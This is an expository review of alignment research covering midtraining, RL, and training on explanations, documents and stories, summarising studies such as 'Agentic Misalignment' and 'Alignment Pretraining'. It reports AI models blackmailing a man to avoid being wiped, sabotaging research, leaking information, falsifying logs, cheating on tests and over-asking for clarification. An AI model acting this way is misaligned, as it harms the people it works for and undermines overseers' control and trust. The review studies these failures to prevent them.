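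In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this idea on models with 100 million parameters, which they pretrained entirely on computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. RL on more problems in this range made the models more reliable but did not increase the share of such problems they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, did extend what they could solve.

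When the researchers spent part of the computing budget on midtraining with problems at the edge of the models' ability, the models did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than with RL alone on the same budget. They also found that a small amount of pretraining data from a new setting can determine whether RL carries a skill over to it, for example from problems about zoos to problems about schools. RL failed to do this when at most 0.1% of the pretraining data came from the new setting, but succeeded with 1%, even though those examples were all very simple.

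#### Why Llama responded poorly to RL

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question by giving two ordinary pretrained models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, identical RL on mathematics problems. Qwen gradually wrote longer solutions and improved substantially. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and its scores hardly improved.

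The researchers suspected that the difference came from pretraining, so they gave Llama 20 billion tokens of midtraining with different mixtures and repeated the RL after each. The quality of mathematical web pages mattered most. Models midtrained on two different collections of these pages scored similarly before RL, but RL then improved one a lot and the other only a little.

They then replaced 10% of the web pages with worked solutions. Long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the reasoning, improved RL results but made RL unstable, with sudden jumps in answer length. Short solutions didn't help until the researchers also included 1% instruction data. To stabilise RL after training on long solutions, they used a more detailed prompt and raised the length limit in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

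The final recipe trained Llama in two parts. The first used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, at a constant learning rate. The second used another 20 billion with a falling learning rate and had three versions, whose data included long solutions, short solutions or both. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 21.7 in the first part. The second part raised it to 23.5 with long solutions, 25.5 with short ones and 27.3 with both. After RL, the version trained on long solutions did best, about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

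Many of the long solutions came from stronger reasoning models, so Llama was partly learning to imitate those models. The gains also depended on how closely the questions resembled the benchmarks, which agrees with the proximity results of Liu and colleagues. All the tests were about mathematics, so they don't show whether this much specialised training damaged Llama's other abilities.

#### Other sources of reasoning data

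Midtraining data may not need to come from a stronger model. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes midtraining a model on its own solutions, produced with a range of problem-solving strategies. Averaged over several benchmarks, the model solved 44.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts with RL alone, and 48.1% when it was first midtrained on 16 strategies. Using 64 strategies gave 47.6%, possibly because it is harder for RL to compare strategies when a group of 16 answers cannot include them all.

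Another option is to add written reasoning to the midtraining text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Llama 3 8B gained substantially more from later RL when it was midtrained on text with added reasoning than on raw text. The researchers also used RL during midtraining, and those models kept their lead through 1,000 steps of later RL. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) used a similar approach for code. Models trained this way scored on average 4 points higher than models given ordinary next-token midtraining and 8 points higher than the base models.

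#### Choosing a mixture by its results after RL

Tests of the base model can miss much of what midtraining has done, so a developer who relies on them may stop midtraining too early. Wang and colleagues compared versions of Llama after 70 and 100 billion tokens of midtraining on mathematical web pages. The two scored about the same before RL, but the version with more midtraining was better afterward.

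A short round of RL on each candidate is a more informative test. Ettinger and colleagues did this with two early versions of Olmo 3. The version with too little reasoning data in its midtraining never began writing longer solutions during RL, and it did not learn to check its answers or go back and try another approach.

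## Teaching behaviour by demonstration, explanation and documents

A developer can teach a behaviour by showing the model examples, explaining the reasons for it, or writing documents about an AI that behaves that way. The usual advice favours examples in post-training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried all three on a problem that examples alone had failed to fix.

### The blackmail test

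*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 leading models as agents that could act on their own instead of only answering questions. Each model worked towards a harmless business goal at an invented company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped, argue against it, or threaten to reveal the affair.

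Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Often, models that blackmailed wrote in their reasoning that doing so was ethically doubtful but that their assigned goal mattered more.

Kutasov and colleagues used this scenario and two others, one where the model can sabotage research and one where it can frame someone for a crime. They call such temptations honeypots. In their fine-tuning experiments, the misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, averaged across the three scenarios.

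### Where the behaviour came from

Post-training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from pretraining and post-training did too little to remove it. Kutasov and colleagues think the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools, so the model was hardly trained to behave well as an agent. They suggest that it therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do.

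Some of their evidence fits this well. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to the Claude character. When they ran a reduced version of the alignment training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell slightly, then levelled off early in the training. When they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, the rate fell significantly with no change to the later training. This last result shows that documents can change the behaviour, but not that pretraining caused it.

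In another company's model, the same behaviour came largely from fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes training the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The model blackmailed people in the test after training on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly did not after training on Olmo's original responses to the same prompts.

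The researchers traced much of the difference to 540 prompts where one of the responses involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They think the model learned a readiness to play roles, which led to blackmail when the scenario called for a villain. This is close to Anthropic's idea of a dramatic story, although the source is different. Both accounts also imply that bad examples in the data need to be replaced with good ones, not just removed.

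### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on examples of resisting temptation. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, collected the model's own responses, and used a language model to select about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right decision in a very similar situation. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RL worked even less well.

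They then changed how they generated the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt. They removed these instructions before training, so the instructions affected the trained model only through the responses. The best set of instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans even when it found a rule unjust.

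The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets but explained its reasons more fully in the new one. In one original example, an AI that assesses damage to ships weighs speed against safety at length and dismisses sabotage in a sentence. In a new one, an AI that could falsify performance records considers its duty to be honest, objects openly to its employer's unfair measure, and looks for a proper way to raise the matter. Training on the new responses cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar with equal sets of 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

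| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same with fuller ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, the user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant only gives advice, with no goal of its own to protect and nobody threatening to replace it. Surprisingly, training on this set worked as well as training on one 28 times its size that closely imitated the test.

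The model trained on advice also did better on a wider range of behaviour. It had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misconduct. Training on honeypots had brought no such improvement. This makes honeypot training risky, because it lowers the score on the honeypot test without doing much about the underlying problem, and the developer loses a way of detecting that problem.

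Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 also trained on honeypots, so the later models' scores are more informative.

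#### The same transfer in another laboratory

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, found that ethical training on chats can also carry over to agentic behaviour in a model from a different company. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a set of principles adapted mainly from Claude's constitution and had it write pairs of dilemmas that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. For each dilemma, the model wrote 16 responses with the principles in its prompt and judged which was best. The researchers then trained it on the chosen responses without the principles in the prompt.

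The training data contained only single exchanges about dilemmas, with no tools. On the agentic misalignment scenarios, the share of runs with unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On a separate test of harmful requests that require tools, the harm score fell less, from 22.6 to 14.8.

A simpler version of the method, which used plainer prompts and trained the model on one response to each in which it had reasoned about the principles, reached 11.6% on the agentic scenarios. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model on its own reasoning about the principles, and the carefully built dilemmas added less.

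Kutasov and colleagues also found an easy way to widen the range of RL exercises. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat exercises in which users make harmful requests. The tools didn't help with the task and the users' messages stayed the same, but the misalignment rate on the honeypots still fell somewhat faster than with the plain chats, probably because the exercises looked a little more like an agent's work.

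### Writing the advice

Claude Sonnet 4 produced the advice data itself. (Opus 4 was more capable, but also more prone to blackmail.) The process has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Have Claude draft the conversation's opening.
4. Have Claude revise it, for example so that the user sounds more like a real person.
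5. Generate a response, with instructions in the system prompt to follow the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and the relevant section to a new copy of Claude, which rewrites the response to follow the constitution more closely.

In one example, a security engineer for a power grid says that attacks now move faster than staff can approve countermeasures. A person has to authorise any measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The engineer asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number and says the people responsible for the grid should decide. It asks what caused the earlier accident and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

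Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely better than no training at all. The responses from step 5 covered the same dilemmas in the same format, and the model that wrote them was told to follow the constitution, so none of these features explains why the advice data worked. Similar instructions had been enough to make the honeypot data effective. Perhaps responses need to be better when the training situations are less like the test.

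The advice data is not fully independent of the test, though. Claude planned the dilemmas after reading a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. Many of the dilemmas, like the one about the power grid, are about human control over automated systems. The model has therefore already practised the principle it needs when it meets the new situation in the blackmail test.

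The Tarn company could use the same method for its rule against telling customers to open the battery case. Besides refusals, it could write conversations in which a shop manager asks whether staff may open the case to save a customer a week's wait. The assistant would explain the danger and suggest another way to help. If the company later lets the model send out repair instructions by itself, these conversations might do more to make the model follow the rule than thousands of refusals without explanations.

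### How much the reasons matter

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why a behaviour makes sense. Their comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instructions that led to better reasoning also asked for honesty and respect for human decisions. The responses may therefore have shown better conduct as well as better explanations.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a tighter comparison on a trivial behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions in which the final answer is in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as what gift to buy. After training on the examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training response also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 94.5%. The rate was just as high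 when they left the boxed answers out of the loss, so the model did not need direct practice in writing them.

But when they replaced the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. This sentence, which has nothing to do with boxes, produced about 60% of the gain, and the researchers cannot explain why. The original sentence also states a policy without giving a reason. The experiment shows that a few added words can greatly change how far a behaviour spreads, but it is only partial evidence that their meaning is responsible.

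A larger experiment found almost no benefit from reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to American interests. The three models differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability. None did better than the original model on the agentic misalignment test, and two did somewhat worse.

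This is evidence against the idea that adding reasons to a constitution always makes it work better. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in the training responses, because all three models learned from responses that included reasoning about the rules before the answer. Loyalty to a country is also an odd reason for avoiding harm, and each constitution had only one training run. Together, the experiments strongly support training on careful, well-argued responses over ones that merely avoid the wrong action. They don't show how much of the benefit depends on the model learning the reasons.

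### Constitution documents and stories

If the advice worked by teaching principles, teaching them directly made sense. The constitution is a natural source, since Anthropic wrote it to explain the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution, then on a small set of ordinary chats so that the models could act as assistants.

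The best documents imitated the variety of the web, with blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as in a student essay. Some were neutral or critical. To get this variety, Claude listed about a hundred types of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted documents for each subtype, and a new copy of Claude revised them.

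The researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI behaves well. A story can describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions, so it can show the reasons for the character's decisions. Many of the characters set boundaries, dealt calmly with their own mistakes or kept their composure. Many stories described ordinary difficult conversations with users, and they were not specifically about blackmail. Adding the stories cut blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

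Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens, over 100 times the size of the advice set. These figures are not directly comparable with the 22% and 1% in the fine-tuning experiments because they count only blackmail. The starting models also differed: the document experiments used a base model with a little chat training, whereas the advice experiments used a finished assistant.

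The content of the training material matters as well as its format. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small open models on advice conversations and stories. Material based on Claude's constitution made the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers, while similar material based on a handbook about careful work made them easier to trick.

The evidence that documents teach better than chats do is less clear for values than for facts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers. However, the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens, so the format may have had little to do with the difference. The advantage also disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

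#### Claude's beliefs and the model's own

A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. In Anthropic's experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. This suggests that they had learned more than the text, but many of these models differed in how much training they had received, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

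The trained models still answered the same questions differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the Claude character. Adding high-quality chats that follow the constitution did not remove the difference, and even Claude Opus 4.5 shows it. The difference resembles the earlier finding that Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name. A developer who trains on documents about a named assistant should therefore check how the model behaves when the prompt does not use that name.

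#### After harmlessness training

The improvement from documents also has to last through RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitution documents, and then one trained on the same general data, one on high-quality data about avoiding harm, and one on conversations about the model's values. All four then went through RL on exercises that reward harmless behaviour.

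The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout RL, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. But this RL rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, so it was unlikely to undo their effect. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks encouraged cheating. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also reports that documents about good AIs brought no meaningful improvement in realistic chat and agent tests.

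### Documents and chats in Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described trying to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits by similar methods. They wrote documents, such as discussion threads, emails and research papers, about a Gemini that has these traits. They also wrote chats in which the assistant shows the traits while giving advice on difficult problems. They trained some models on one kind of data and others on both.

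The researchers chose four tests that differed from the training chats:

- The model plays a therapist, and a second model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm delusions.
- The model has to reach a performance target that tempts it to break an ethical constraint.
- The model works as an agent with access to email and might leak information when someone threatens its autonomy.
- A second model spends five turns trying to make it violate one particular trait, and changes its approach as the conversation develops.

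Chat fine-tuning improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the gains from chat fine-tuning, but it was less dependable.

The order was reversed for knowledge. When asked open questions about good principles for an AI, models trained on documents named the intended traits much more often than models trained on chats alone. But the early document-trained models did not reliably show the traits in conversation, even though they could list them.

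#### Lost skills and unwanted habits

Training on documents was also difficult. The researchers worked for weeks without a positive result, and the models often lost much of their general ability. This loss can look like better behaviour, because a model that can no longer use tools will not misuse them, and it may give a made-up ethical reason for doing nothing. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, perhaps because it had no chat skills yet for the documents to erase. With the right starting point and some ordinary fine-tuning data added, the final models' general abilities were mostly unchanged.

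The chats had a different weakness. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the researchers wrote chats in which it did so. Each chat was sensible, but the model then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" If every training question calls for a trait, the model can do well in training by always showing it.

To catch such patterns before training, the researchers had a language model read batches of the data, list recurring habits and count how often each appeared. One habit was to begin by validating the user's feelings, which the researchers suspected led the model to accept delusions. They removed the examples that did this and retrained the model. Filtering again did less than expected, reducing the share of the model's own responses that began this way from 26% to 20%. The model confirmed delusions about as often as before, so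 the suspected explanation turned out to be wrong.

They advise anyone with a limited budget to save the best model for criticising and rewriting drafts, which agrees with Anthropic's result for the advice data. They based this on experience and did not test it by leaving the step out. They also modelled their process on Anthropic's, so their support is useful but not fully independent.

### Predicting what else will change

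None of these studies fully explains why training a model on advice to users should prevent it from committing blackmail when it acts as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot explain several of their results. Most of their evidence comes from small and mid-sized Claude models and Anthropic's own tests, and Claude wrote much of the training data. The Qwen and Gemini experiments make it less likely that the effect is specific to Claude, but they do not show how it works.

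It is hard to predict what else a model will learn when its training doesn't include an explanation. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how the training changed their behaviour on 66 values. They also tested ways to predict these changes before training. Predictions made by comparing the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured changes. Comparing the model's internal activity while it applied the values gave a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89.

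Training a model on one principle may therefore have little effect on another that seems closely related. If the Tarn company teaches its model to be careful about batteries, it has to test whether the model is also careful about mains electricity and whether it is still as willing to help with harmless repairs.

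## Whether texts about AI in early training set a model's default behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude used blackmail because it was predicting what an AI in a dramatic story would do. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment extends this idea to pretraining as a whole. Pretraining text, including science fiction and safety research papers, contains many accounts of AIs that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on this text may learn to predict such behaviour from AIs, and then behave that way itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI.

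A common account of pretrained models makes this more exact. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters. Given a prompt c, the probability of an action a is then

P(a | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · P(a | k, c),

where P(k | c) is how strongly the prompt suggests character k. If many of the AIs in the training text are villains, the words "You are an AI assistant" give villains a larger share of the total. Post-training also changes these shares, so the hypothesis matters in practice only if some of the original pattern survives it.

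Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, set out the hypothesis in a 2025 essay but still described it as "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Some people have told the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about misaligned AIs, that such writing could cause the misalignment it warns about. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, gives theoretical and empirical reasons not to be too concerned.

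### Four models with different texts about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The main difference was what the text said about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text, including whatever it said about AI.
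- For the filtered model, a list of keywords removed most documents about AI, as well as those in which robots or other non-human minds do harm. The list was deliberately broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including many harmless articles.
- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI behaves badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
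- The alignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus a similar amount about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-choice questions from texts on AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, such as news reports and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook.

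All four models then had the same post-training, with SFT on about 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer, with no system prompt for the post-trained models.

| Model | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
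| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the alignment model chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%. Removing texts about AI helped much less than adding ones about well-behaved AIs, and after post-training, doing both was hardly better than only adding them.

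The differences also persisted after further SFT on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, but the aligned documents did not protect against fine-tuning on harmful advice. General ability fell slightly, by 2 to 4 points on average across seven benchmarks.

#### What the scores show

A model that chooses at random scores 50% on these questions, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text gives a model a tendency to behave badly. That model may just have learned no clear pattern for how an AI would act. The filtered model scored 14 points lower, which is better evidence for the hypothesis, but each model was trained only once, and the filter removed a lot of text besides stories about dangerous AIs.

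A model can also score low without special documents. Tice and colleagues tested the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which chose the misaligned answer to 15% of the article questions after its own post-training, close to the alignment model's 13%. Olmo 3 differs from that model in many ways, including much more pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show what lowered its score. But a developer with a stronger model and more thorough post-training may gain less from the documents than the table suggests.

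It probably also helped that the documents resembled the questions. The researchers tried two sets of fiction in midtraining, one of them made up of classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Both sets did much worse than the documents based on test scenarios. The researchers suggest this may be because many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, or because a model this small can't apply an example from everyday life to a high-stakes decision. Stories did reduce misconduct in Anthropic's experiments, but those models had also trained on documents about the constitution.

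### Adding the documents early or late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end. Some models received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the text. Others received the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, mixed half and half with earlier data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers on the article questions, measured after post-training and again with no system prompt.

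| When the documents were added | Aligned AIs, base model | Aligned AIs, after post-training | Misaligned AIs, base model | Misaligned AIs, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| After midtraining | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Adding documents about misaligned AIs late in training made the base models choose badly well over 50% of the time. This is much clearer evidence that such texts can make a model choose badly than the 51% in the main experiment. Late documents also changed the base models more than documents spread throughout training did, but post-training removed more of the benefit from good examples when they were added late.

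The researchers conclude that midtraining provides most of the benefit, but this depends on the prompt. After post-training, the midtraining-only model kept about half of the improvement when it had no system prompt, and about four fifths when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Adding the documents after midtraining kept nearly all of the improvement in both cases. This might be because the documents came last or because they were less diluted, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The models that saw documents throughout also received eleven times as many tokens of them, so their small lead after post-training doesn't prove that starting early is better.

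Adding texts about AI late in training is cheaper. Training one of these models from start to finish cost about $35,000, while a billion tokens of synthetic documents cost about $500. Geodesic Research, the group that led the study, has since moved away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job" and lets it work with larger models.

#### The same text at different times

A more recent paper, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), kept the amount of text equal and found a large advantage for starting early. The added text consisted of short first-person comments in which an assistant reflects on a web document in light of a constitution, rather than descriptions of AIs. A language model wrote these comments for about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens,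 and another trained on the same comments only at the end. Both then had the same SFT.

On two-option moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model that saw the comments early in training chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw them late. The late model did no better on this test than a model that had never seen the comments. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

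The early advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may miss it. Most of the advantage also depended on SFT responses written in the same voice as the comments, and did not appear with ordinary responses. Minder and colleagues did not test whether any of it survives RL.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs making nearly the same choices as in the test, and a model might pick up such specific expectations late in training. Learning to apply a set of values to unfamiliar dilemmas may take training in many more contexts. Nobody has yet tested this by adding each kind of text both early and late in training.

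Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found no single best time to start a related method, which rewrites harmful web text as warnings and refusals. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on harmless text and added the rewritten text from the beginning, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the later starts generally gave the safest base models and assistants. Starting from the beginning was best when a search procedure discarded continuations the model itself rated as likely to be harmful. An earlier start also meant more safety text in total, so timing was not the only difference.

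### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model with post-training closer to that of a commercial product. The researchers used three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs and another on as many about misaligned AIs. The third copy received neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training that might hide or amplify the documents' effect. The copies ended up equally capable.

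As expected, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did best on Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained without such documents came second, and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, especially on the textbook questions, and all three copies scored much better overall.

The order did not hold in seven chat tests, which included deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, a blackmail scenario, and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. On five of the seven, the copies trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AIs scored about the same. The aligned documents gave better results on blackmail, while the misaligned documents did so on difficult decisions in fields such as health and law, where the model should show concern for people's long-term welfare.

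The agentic tests checked whether the models would secretly break rules, and whether they would cheat on programming tasks that could not be passed honestly. The three copies' average scores across these tests did not differ significantly. The copy trained on aligned AIs was the least likely to collude with another agent or falsify logs, but it did worst on a task that involved checking long documents.

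### When documents about bad AIs help

Even more surprisingly, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well on every chat test as models trained on neither. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour from RL more efficiently. Both sets describe the same dilemmas and discuss the option the AI turned down, so a model trained on either should become familiar with deception, oversight and sabotage as things that matter to people who work on AI.

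Tice and colleagues report a similar result in their first table. After post-training, the model trained throughout on texts about misaligned AIs chose badly 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. This makes sense for their models, whose post-training included safety examples. OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct solutions to reasoning problems, so it is harder to see what bad behaviour it could have targeted. But results on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during RL, so the training must have changed more than problem-solving.

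OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising when they were being tested, which could raise their scores without changing how they behave elsewhere. Another explanation is that extra training on documents of any kind helps. The comparison copy had no extra training, so a fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have helped test this.

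Documents with a reassuring message can also make behaviour worse. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that present cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped the model could then learn to cheat during RL without becoming worse in other ways. Instead, it became more misaligned than a model that learned to cheat without the documents, possibly because the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment. This fits the idea that a model learns to associate subjects at least as readily as it learns the intended lesson.

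### Why the two studies differ

The studies by Tice and colleagues and OpenAI used the same kind of documents but differed in almost everything else.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| When the documents were added | Throughout, in midtraining or just after it | After pretraining |
| Amount | 5.5 billion or 500 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
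| Other text mixed in | About 99%, or half | None |
| Post-training | SFT and preference tuning, with some safety examples | SFT and RL on reasoning, without safety training |
| Tests | Mainly two-option questions | The same questions, chats and agentic tasks |

The best-supported explanation is how closely each test resembles the documents. OpenAI ran all the tests on the same three models, and the documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less. Tice and colleagues measured the effect of their documents mainly with multiple-choice questions. Their models were too weak to test on agentic tasks, where the large effects might also have faded. This is one more reason for the Tarn company to test its rule about the battery case in long conversations as well as with direct questions.

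It is less clear whether the effects last through post-training. OpenAI states in its summary that they tend to disappear during reasoning post-training, but on the original questions the expected order still held at the end. Anthropic's gains from documents lasted through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. Neither laboratory put the same midtrained model through both kinds of RL, so it is unknown whether safety training would have preserved the difference that disappeared on OpenAI's chat tests.

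Nobody has tested these documents on models of different sizes while keeping the rest of the training the same. Related work shows no simple trend. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early training grew with model size, but they also increased the amount of text, and both models were small. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach models that AIs misbehave only in a specially marked context. This reduced later misalignment in a model with 120 billion parameters, but did not work reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion. They think the method is sensitive to training settings, which could also explain some of the difference between Tice and colleagues' results and OpenAI's.

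Researchers have directly tested the time of insertion only in small models. OpenAI added its documents late and suggests that earlier ones might last better through RL. Minder and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't establish it. The effect of mixing in other text is also unknown. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents mixed with less other text lasted better through post-training, so OpenAI's decision not to mix in other text doesn't obviously explain its weaker results.

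OpenAI also tried only one kind of document, fictional scenarios in which an AI makes a choice. It suggests testing descriptions of a model's rules and examples of reasoning about them. Anthropic's constitution documents did improve behaviour in its own agentic tests. Training copies of the same model on each set of documents, with the same post-training and tests, would show how much the content matters.

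## How later training overrides what documents taught

Tice and colleagues used the same post-training for all their models, as did OpenAI, so neither study could show which features of post-training preserve the effect of documents. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied the later training. In its main experiment, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples undid most of the effect of training on 190 million tokens of documents.

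### Fair rules or profit

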